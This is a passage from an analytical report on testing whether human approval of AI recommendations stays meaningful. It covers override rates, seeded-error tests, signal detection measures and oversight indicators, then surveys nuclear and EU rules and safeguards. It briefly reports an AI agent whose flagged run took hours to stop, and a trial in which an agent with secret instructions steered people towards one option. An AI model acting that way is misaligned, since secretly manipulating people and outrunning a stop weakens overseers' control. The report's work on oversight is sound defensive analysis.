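| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 392 | 200 |

The random reviewer makes nearly twice as many wrong decisions as the software would make alone, yet overrides it just as often as the careful reviewer does.

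Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, H the share of wrong ones that a reviewer refuses, and F the share of right ones that the reviewer refuses. Then

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

An office cannot work out H from the override rate and e alone, because many combinations of H and F give the same override rate.

Trends in the override rate are also hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less over time, which could mean that they are giving in to it. But disagreement can also fall because the software has improved. If the software's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, a reviewer who still catches 80 per cent of errors and never rejects good advice will go from overriding 8 per cent of recommendations to 1.6 per cent, despite reviewing as well as before.

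Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. This comparison exposes a person who approves everything, but the random reviewer would pass, since the override rate and the error rate are both 2 per cent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

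An auditor could also redo a sample of the approvals. Two per cent of the random reviewer's approvals are wrong, so a sample of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. This matches a rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) that it takes roughly 3/q error-free audits to support a claim that the error rate is below q.

Audits work well when someone can establish the right answer afterwards, such as whether a person owed a welfare debt. Nobody can establish whether an outbreak would have followed if a minister had kept the airports open, so testing decisions like that requires cases whose right answers are fixed in advance.

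### Seeded errors

Testers can check whether people still refuse bad recommendations by seeding errors, which are recommendations made wrong on purpose. At the invented health ministry, a tester could duplicate two sewage files in a copy of the data, send the resulting recommendation to the epidemiologists on duty, and record whether they refuse it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar test for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The planted proposals are materially wrong but harmless, and the system blocks them before they take effect. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked in much the same way.

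Airports have far more experience with the method. Their version, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million tests in which software added a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a bag. The tests covered 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 2.9 per cent of bags included one. With about 100 tests per screener in a half-year, some 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. That is enough to compare groups, but the researchers recommend at least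 80 per cent for decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

Screeners who had caught more of the projected images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to get such items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners found 79 per cent of them.

But screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would stop 90 per cent of real weapons. Buser and colleagues cite a study at an international airport in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years, but the data do not show whether the screeners improved or came to recognise the images.

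The airport evidence therefore supports using seeded errors to compare people or periods, but not to estimate how many real errors get through. It also provides little evidence about deference to machines, because the X-ray machines in the study had no automatic detection of explosives and so gave screeners no recommendation to approve.

Planting errors to test reviewers can also improve their performance. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is partly why airports insert images of fake threats into baggage X-rays. If an office stops planting errors after measuring a good catch rate, its reviewers may become less alert.

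### Which errors to plant

Seeded errors can be easier to catch than the machine's own. A tester might plant a misplaced decimal point, while the software's real weakness is a plausible forecast that rests on an outdated assumption the reviewers share. Ghanem's ratio for shared errors can reveal this:

ρ = share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently seeded errors that the reviewer misses

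If epidemiologists miss 20 per cent of seeded errors but 50 per cent of the software's own, the ratio ρ is 2.5, and a test that used only seeded errors would make them look much better at catching the software's mistakes than they are. A ratio of 1 means that they find the software's mistakes no harder to spot than seeded ones. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher for people who see the machine's answer before forming their own view, but has not tested this. Measuring the ratio requires a collection of the software's real mistakes, which an office can build for hospital forecasts but hardly for recommendations to close a country.

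The test should include omissions as well as false statements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives but only 40 per cent of the false negatives. A ministry that planted only false outbreaks would not learn whether its analysts notice a real outbreak that the software left out.

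Testers should also ask for the reason behind each refusal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models that review other systems' recommendations, separately counts cases in which the reviewer both rejects an error and says what was wrong. An epidemiologist who refuses the faulty closure because "the timing feels wrong", without noticing the duplicate files, is right only by luck.

### Telling reluctance from lost ability

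A reviewer can catch fewer errors because they have become reluctant to refuse or because they can no longer tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is again the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of right ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The value d' measures how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and is zero for the random reviewer, whose H and F are equal. The value c measures reluctance to refuse, and is positive when the reviewer leans towards approving.

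Take an invented office whose software is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused (H) | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Right recommendations refused (F) | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d') | 2.12 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Reluctance to refuse (c) | 0.22 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Override rate | 11.4% | 3.0% | 10.4% |

In the second year, the reviewers catch far fewer errors, although their ability to spot them has hardly changed. They now want more proof before they reject a recommendation, perhaps because a colleague got into trouble for rejecting one. More training would not help much, since they can already see what is wrong. By the third year they have lost much of their ability to spot errors, and encouraging them to speak up would mostly lead them to reject more sound recommendations.

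A manager who watched only the override rate would worry in the second year and relax in the third, when the rate is almost back to its old level but the office is at its worst.

The catch rate alone can mislead in the opposite direction. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of a reviewer that rejects 99 per cent of wrong recommendations and 58 per cent of right ones. Its catch rate is almost perfect, but its d' is 2.12, the same as the office's in the first year. It catches more errors only because it rejects most recommendations. A test therefore has to include recommendations known to be right as well as seeded errors. Airports usually lack evidence of how often screeners stop bags wrongly, because screeners have many legitimate reasons to stop a bag without a weapon, such as a large bottle of water.

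The formulas assume that a reviewer's levels of suspicion follow a bell curve for right recommendations and another, equally wide, for wrong ones, which is only roughly true. They also give no finite result when a reviewer catches every wrong recommendation, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21.

A fall in d' does not by itself prove deskilling either, because reviewers may have lost access to the raw data or have too little time to read it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and it distinguishes whether the overseer had the relevant information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly. An office could test for lost skill separately by giving its reviewers some of the test cases again with full data and no deadline. If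 their d' recovers, they still have the skill, and their working conditions caused the fall.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

The number of seeded errors determines how early an office can detect a decline. With the numbers of seeded errors below, an office has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate between two periods, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period |
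|---|---|
| From 80% to 70% | About 294 |
| From 80% to 60% | About 82 |
| From 80% to 30% | About 15 |

A collapse is easy to detect, but detecting erosion while it is still easy to reverse takes many more tests. An office that seeded errors at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent would need to handle about 2,800 recommendations to include 82 of them. A team that reviews 1,000 alerts a day could do this in three days. A cabinet that receives one major recommendation a month would need almost seven years, even if every recommendation was a test.

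Pooling results across a team helps, but it can hide a person who has stopped checking. If nine of ten analysts catch 80 per cent of errors and one catches none, the team's average is 72 per cent, and distinguishing that from 80 per cent would take hundreds of tests.

### Indicators for the four conditions

Catch rates fall only after review has worsened. An inspector can get an earlier warning by measuring the four conditions that make control possible. Ghanem pairs similar conditions with indicators for software security. The table adapts this approach to an office that prepares grave decisions.

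| Condition | Indicator | What a decline would show | How early | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Share of key evidence with a non-machine source | The office can no longer check the system from outside | Often years before a missed error | Cite sources that nobody opened |
| Enough time | Time per case, compared with its difficulty | Hard cases no longer get extra attention | Within months | Leave files open on the screen |
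| Competence | Performance on test cases without the system | Staff are losing skill or effort | After the loss has begun | Choose easy cases or the best staff |
| Competence | Time the office needs to produce an answer without the system | The fallback is decaying | At the next unannounced drill | Keep a backup ready on the day of a known drill |
| Competence and freedom to refuse | Judgements recorded before the advice is seen, and how often they change afterwards | People no longer form or defend their own view | Within weeks | Enter a vague view, or look at the advice first |
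| Freedom to refuse | What happens to people who override | Refusal has become costly | Sometimes after a single case | Praise one person publicly and punish others informally |

The evidence indicator needs a strict definition of a source. A brief may cite a hospital report, a news article and an analyst's note that were all selected and summarised by one language model. An inspector would have to trace each important claim back to a person or instrument whose information reached the office without passing through that model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also measuring whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The minister who phoned the hospital would score higher on this measure than the one who signed within a minute.

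Average review time can stay the same while analysts spend much less time on hard cases. Suppose 5 per cent of cases are hard, and analysts spend 40 minutes on each hard case and 4 minutes on each routine one, an average of 5.8 minutes. If they later spend 21 minutes on each hard case and 5 on each routine one, the average is still 5.8. Faster review can also be a sign of experience, so an inspector should worry most when time on hard cases and the catch rate fall together.

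Staff's unaided performance is hard to interpret without a measurement from before the software arrived. Even with that measurement, a decline is hard to explain if staffing and workload changed at the same time, as the dispute over the Polish colonoscopy study shows. Testing staff on the same cases each year would remove some of that uncertainty, but they would eventually remember the cases.

The time staff need to work without the system matters only in relation to the deadline. An office that can produce a rough epidemic forecast by hand in one day has a usable fallback for a decision due in two. If the forecast starts taking four days, the office still has people who know the method, but they can't finish before the minister has to decide.

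If analysts record their judgements before they see the system's recommendations, an inspector can see who changes their mind. When an analyst disagrees with the system in 100 cases and adopts its answer in 95, the inspector can review those 95 and ask what persuaded her. If recorded disagreements become rare, the analyst may have learned from a good system or may only have adopted its way of framing problems. Deliberately putting errors into some recommendations can help to distinguish the two possibilities, because an analyst who has learned well should still notice them.

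Officials usually override major recommendations too rarely for statistics to show whether they are free to refuse. If six people have done so in ten years, an inspector will learn more by interviewing all six, and the colleagues who saw what happened to them, than by calculating their promotion rate.

Ghanem also suggests using drills to measure how long it takes to stop a system. An incident at OpenAI shows why the right to stop a system is not enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that.

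All of these indicators lose value once people's careers depend on them. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear a low score for missed errors may start refusing good recommendations, which is another reason to measure F. An office could limit the damage by reporting results for teams and keeping individual scores out of promotion decisions, but that would make it harder to help an analyst who has stopped checking.

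### The frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Recent frameworks treat a human's presence as weak evidence of control, but propose different measures. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU institutions' privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. The random reviewer fails that standard because decisions get worse. The paper also proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting on its own. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which would have to show that its reviewers make a difference before it could count them as a safeguard.

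Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing who oversees a system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. The template helps find such gaps before anything goes wrong, but users must set their own thresholds. They must also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which nobody can measure for events that may happen once in a century.

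Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, come closest to directly measuring whether human approval has become a formality. They want AI companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as deploying a new model, and to report how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals. They note that companies have tested their automated monitors this way but have published no comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. The measure would work equally well for a ministry if it also counted how often people reject sound proposals, which Pistillo and colleagues leave out.

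Ghanem's framework covers the most conditions and includes testable hypotheses, but it comes from a conceptual article that reports no new data. Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose their indicators in a position paper. Threat image projection has much better evidence behind it, because researchers checked it against a separate test with real objects. Until someone does the same for the newer indicators, a good score on them is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a dangerous recommendation.

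### Measuring who really decides

None of these frameworks contains a tested measure of how much authority has moved from people to machines. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) comes close by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It treats the allocation of authority as one dimension of workplace design, but it concerns ordinary jobs. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* describes a progression in which operators choose among options a machine has selected, and later only set limits in advance. This helps classify a system by its formal design, but it would not show that the same system had gained influence over the same officers since last year.

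An experiment could produce such a number. Researchers would give two similar groups of officials the same file on an outbreak. One group would see a recommendation to close the airports and the other a recommendation to keep them open. The machine's influence is the difference between the shares that choose closure:

influence = share closing after advice to close − share closing after advice to stay open

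If 60 per cent of officials choose to close after advice to close, and 50 per cent do so after advice to stay open, the advice has an influence of 10 percentage points and the officials are mostly deciding from their own reading of the file. If the figures are 95 and 5 per cent, the influence is 90 points and the officials add almost nothing. Repeating the experiment every year with new files would show whether authority was shifting between the officials and the machine.

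Unlike seeded errors, this would work even when experts disagree about the right answer. Its weakness is that strong influence is not always bad, since officials may reasonably follow a system with a good record. Strong influence would be most worrying in unfamiliar cases, or when the file contained clear evidence against the advice.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. That suggests strong influence, but the figure alone does not show how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. The experiment's second group would supply that comparison.

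### Nuclear decisions

All these methods are hardest to apply to nuclear decisions. No president has received a real recommendation to launch in response to a nuclear attack, so there are no approvals to audit. Officers face real alerts about missile tests and space launches, but a good record on those is weak evidence of how they would perform in a large attack with jammed sensors.

Planting a false attack in the live warning system would be reckless. In 1979, fighter aircraft took off after a training scenario got into live computers. A planted error at an airport delays a screener by a few seconds, but a false warning of nuclear attack could lead to military movements that an adversary might detect and respond to. Blocking the test before it takes effect would reduce the danger, but the block would have to work every time.

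Frequent tests could also teach officers to assume that alarms are drills. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no test image. If a warning centre had one unplanned false alarm every ten years and one planted alarm every month, 120 of every 121 alarms without an attack would be tests. An officer who assumed that an alarm was a drill would nearly always be right, and might assume the same during a war.

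Tests therefore have to run on separate simulators. A centre with 50 officers could give each officer two seeded errors a year. The resulting 100 results would be enough to detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share of errors the group catches. Collecting the 82 results needed to detect the same fall in a single officer would take 41 years. A president who did one such exercise a year would face eight wrong recommendations in two full terms, too few to detect even a fall from 80 to 30 per cent.

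A simulator also can't make officers believe that millions of people may be about to die. And because they know that something is likely to happen, they may be more alert than on duty. A centre could reduce this effect by running whole shifts on recorded data, most of them without any planted error. It could also remove a real event from the software's summary and see whether anyone notices it in the raw data.

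The most practical indicator for nuclear warning is the share of evidence that comes from a non-machine source, because an inspector can measure it without waiting for an alarm or running an exercise. Engineers can count how many sensors officers can read directly, without the software that combines them, and repeat the count after every upgrade. In 1979, direct access to satellites and radars helped officers recognize a false alarm. If an upgrade removed that access, the inspector would know at once, perhaps decades before the next serious false alarm. A command could game the count by keeping a separate display that nobody has time to read, so simulator tests should also record whether officers use it.

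Staff can also hold drills without the software, provided that a backup team keeps the real watch. For a launch decision, the fallback has to work within a few minutes. One that takes an hour could help staff investigate a false alarm afterwards, but it could not prevent a launch.

Secrecy is also a problem, because the command that runs the exercises usually controls the results. Robodebt showed that an institution can hide evidence against its own system even when the victims can complain. Inspectors from outside the command would be harder to mislead if they had security clearance and could choose the test cases. Publishing detailed results would be unwise, since an adversary could infer from a low catch rate that false data might work.

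People without clearance can look only for indirect signs. *Signals in the Noise* lists procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as possible evidence that an institution is drifting, and rates them as easy to collect but of medium value for detection. If a government signed a contract to merge the analysis of satellite and radar data and then cut the number of analysts, legislators would have good reason to ask how officers now check a warning. The records would not show whether those officers had stopped using their own judgement, and much of the nuclear budget is secret.

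## Rules and safeguards for keeping human approval real

If an inspector finds that warning officers can no longer read the radar without the software, nothing changes unless a rule requires the command to restore their access. Most existing rules on AI in grave decisions require a person to be involved. Fewer require that person to be able to judge the machine's recommendation, and the rules that come closest to requiring this do not apply to launching nuclear weapons or closing a country's airports.

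### Nuclear pledges and American law

In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, but the word "informing" extends the promise to the assessments a president reads. The promise still requires only that a human be present, because an officer who forwards a machine's assessment without reading it is arguably "involved".

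Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" as armed forces develop AI. China's agreement was an achievement. But the pledge covers only the final decision, so a president who approved a launch within a minute because software recommended it would still comply.

The wider wording has not lasted in American policy. According to Shanahan, the State Department included the 2022 promise in the original draft of its declaration on responsible military use of AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In July 2024, Senator Ed Markey proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which Congress enacted that December, is narrower.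 Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, US policy is that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of" those decisions.

Turning a launch key counts as a positive human action under Section 1638, though nobody expects a missile crew to reconsider a valid order. The section therefore guards against a machine that launches by itself or accepts a forged command. It does not protect a president whose advisers have all read the same AI-written summary, and AI already helps prepare what they read. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams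 of data.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for 2027 that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This would be a legal prohibition rather than a statement of policy, but the draft would still have to be enacted. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made that month, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

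### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) best describes the danger of erosion. It warns that AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could reduce human control by distorting the setting in which leaders decide and by leaving them less time, and it mentions automation bias. It demands "human control and oversight" over all of NC3, not only the launch, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. But it defines neither control nor oversight, and such resolutions are not binding.

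The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France opposed the resolution even though it quotes their own pledge with approval, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against human control. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology.

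At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, so the call does not commit any of them. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty includes five of the nine, but its 2026 review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

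### Rules for other weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is one of the few military rules that use the word "judgment". It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a U.S. government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every case.

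Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that a person may also exercise judgement well before the attack, by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. A commentary in War on the Rocks defends this arrangement, arguing that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack. That defence is fair when the user knows what the weapon will do, and the arrangement amounts to open delegation. But the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it offers little protection against software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon would require a new definition.

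Senior officials can waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must report each waiver and its reasons to Congress within 30 days, which at least leaves a record. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect human judgement if a fast revision shortened testing.

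The Senate committee's draft would make the directive's standard more concrete. Operators would get adequate monitoring data and a way to stop the system. The military would record the data and logic behind each choice of target and collect reports of near misses. An inspector could use all of this to check whether anyone had exercised judgement. The same draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It largely follows a bill that makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

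In September 2026, 128 countries agreed in Geneva on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Drafts from 2025 had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would require more than a person's presence. The countries announced the agreement before publishing the text, and a campaign group accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The countries left the decision on whether to negotiate a treaty to talks in November. Since the text concerns weapons that attack without human intervention, it is unlikely to cover a machine that advises a person.

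### European civil law

European law has gone furthest towards requiring human judgement rather than mere human presence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects on them are legal or similarly serious, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Read literally, the rule would not cover a decision that a person had merely signed. Data protection authorities therefore advised that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough.

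In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank, not SCHUFA, had refused the loan, but the court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This comes close to a legal test for formal ratification, because it depends on what determined the outcome rather than who formally approved it.

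Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets welfare benefits. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard the output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules give overseers the formal power to refuse a recommendation, but they don't set a minimum time for review, require evidence from outside the system, protect officials who override it, or require proof that overseers catch errors.

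The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires of the human |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Political promise | Presence, including when others prepare the evidence |
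| Biden-Xi agreement, 2024 | Political promise | Presence at the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy set by US law | An action when carrying out the president's decision |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Not binding | Control and oversight, both undefined |
| Call by the ban treaty's parties, 2026 | Not binding on nuclear states | Control, undefined |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding in the Pentagon, with waivers | Judgement, possibly only before deployment |
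| Geneva text, 2026 | Not a treaty | Judgement in earlier drafts |
| GDPR Article 22 | Binding | Working judgement, as regulators and the court read it |
| AI Act Article 14 | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | The means for working judgement |

The two European laws would have done little about the invented minister's one-minute approval. Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them, and an order to close a region's airports is not a decision about an individual. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency calls and managing water supplies, but has no obvious entry for software that advises a cabinet on an epidemic. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it does not cover nuclear warning systems.

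### Green's objection

A better-drafted rule might still fail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some stress that officials may overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green's first objection is that all three kinds rely on people to tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do.

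Second, he argues that the rules make matters worse. An agency that would struggle to defend a faulty algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output. The algorithm gains legitimacy, and the official takes the blame when it goes wrong. Robodebt's restored manual step, which did not stop the averaging, is a partial example.

Green would require an institution, before it adopts a system, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. For example, a health ministry would have to publish tests showing how often its epidemiologists caught planted errors in the software's recommendations, and it could not list them as a safeguard if they caught only 5 per cent.

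This puts the burden of proof in the right place, and it would have stopped Robodebt if ministers had seen the 2014 analysis of averaged debts. It is harder to apply to rare decisions. No ministry can show that its oversight works for once-in-a-century epidemics, so a strict reading would bar it from ever using software for them, although its unaided staff have no proven record either. A sensible version would compare staff using the software with unaided staff on simulated outbreaks, and approve the software for narrower jobs where evidence exists, such as forecasting hospital admissions. The approval would also need to expire, because the software and its reviewers change. For nuclear systems, the review would have to go to legislators with security clearance, who are few and depend on the military for most of what they know.

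### Judging before seeing the advice

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The easiest safeguard to adopt is to make officials record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick acceptance of an answer.

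In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to discourage people from accepting an AI's advice without thinking. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they asked. Together, these steps made people follow wrong advice significantly less often than showing them the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The steps also worked best for people who already enjoyed thinking hard, so they may help least with officials who tend to accept advice without much thought.

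Answering first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Whether the step is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. Yan's trainee teachers gained 16.2 percentage points on flawed recommendations by choosing first. If answering first costs δ points on sound recommendations, and a share e of recommendations is wrong, the step improves accuracy when

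e × 16.2 > (1 − e) × δ

Yan found no significant drop in scores when people made their own judgment before seeing sound advice from the machine. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 3 points lower when they went first, but that difference could be due to chance. The two studies scored people differently, so combining their results gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

| Cost on sound advice (δ) | Share of wrong advice above which answering first pays |
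|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.6% |
| 1 point | 5.8% |
| 3 points | 15.6% |

For a duty officer whose software is wrong once in a thousand alerts, even the smallest of these drawbacks outweighs the gain in accuracy. For a cabinet facing a new virus, where the software might be wrong a third of the time, the gain is larger than the drawback in every row. The step also takes little time compared with the decision. The minister could write down what she expects the evidence to show and what would change her mind, and the epidemiologists could roughly estimate the outbreak's growth before they open the software's forecast.

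### Separate evidence and manual practice

An official who answers before seeing the machine's recommendation still needs evidence to base that answer on. Under dual phenomenology, a long-standing rule in American nuclear warning, two different kinds of sensor, in practice infrared satellites and ground radars, should confirm an attack before anyone treats it as certain. The false alarm of 1979 is the best evidence for keeping such channels separate. The rule should cover software as well as sensors, because otherwise it could remain formally in force after an upgrade had merged the two channels.

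A health ministry could copy the rule by requiring that the minister receive at least one piece of evidence for any closure from outside the system. A telephone call to a hospital would be enough. Nobody has tested how many bad recommendations this would stop, but it would cost little, and officials would notice the safeguard had failed if there were nobody to call.

Manual practice has a longer history, but the evidence for it is weak. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. Neither decision came with a trial showing how much practice preserves a skill. The closest thing to such a trial is the colonoscopy research in Poland and Japan. Its results conflict, so rotating people between aided and unaided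 work may not preserve their skill.

Casner's pilots had most trouble with the mental work, so exercises should concentrate on diagnosis. A warning centre gains more from an hour officers spend working out why two sensors disagree than from an hour spent rehearsing the steps for reporting an attack. Rotation also helps because an officer who has just worked without the software still remembers what the raw data look like.

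### Protection for people who override

Training and evidence are wasted if rejecting a machine's recommendation ruins a person's career. Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the 1983 alarm was false, but he later recalled that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during it. The false alarm had also embarrassed the people who built the system.

Civil aviation offers a model. Since 1976, NASA has collected well over a million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The scheme shows that people will admit errors when doing so is safe, though reporting an error afterwards is easier than refusing a recommendation while a superior is waiting.

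For an office that uses decision-support software, the equivalent would be a rule that nobody is penalized for overriding the software if they recorded a reason at the time, even if the software turns out to have been right. In the blame formula, this lowers b₂. Without the recorded reason, the rule would also protect a reviewer who refuses at random. Approvals should need a written reason too, because requiring paperwork only for refusals discourages them.

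Even with formal protection, managers can still deny a promotion to a colleague they find difficult without mentioning the override. No rule can stop voters from punishing a minister for one either. Protection is most useful for the staff below the minister, who see the errors first.

### Fail-safe reviews and changes that buy time

An independent fail-safe review examines a whole nuclear system for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to the use of a weapon. The US defence secretary ordered one in 1990, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress required another in the defence act for 2022. Isabelle Williams, who reported that AI was entering the nuclear enterprise, calls such reviews critical.

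Reviewers can trace a piece of data from the sensor to the president and ask at each step what would happen if it were wrong. They don't need a real alarm to do this, so the rarity of nuclear crises matters less than it does for tests of individual officers. Shanahan wants such studies to include conventional intelligence and targeting systems, map how AI in each could influence nuclear decisions, and share the results with senior leaders. Because the results are mostly secret, outsiders cannot tell whether past reviews led to changes, or whether a command that controlled the reviewers' access kept them away from its worst problem.

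Ending launch on warning would give a president more time to decide, whereas other safeguards help people use the time they already have. The president would no longer have to answer a recommendation within ten minutes, and a false alarm would become clear when no warheads exploded. The United States could do this without waiting for a rival to slow down. In 2013, President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, but the option remains.

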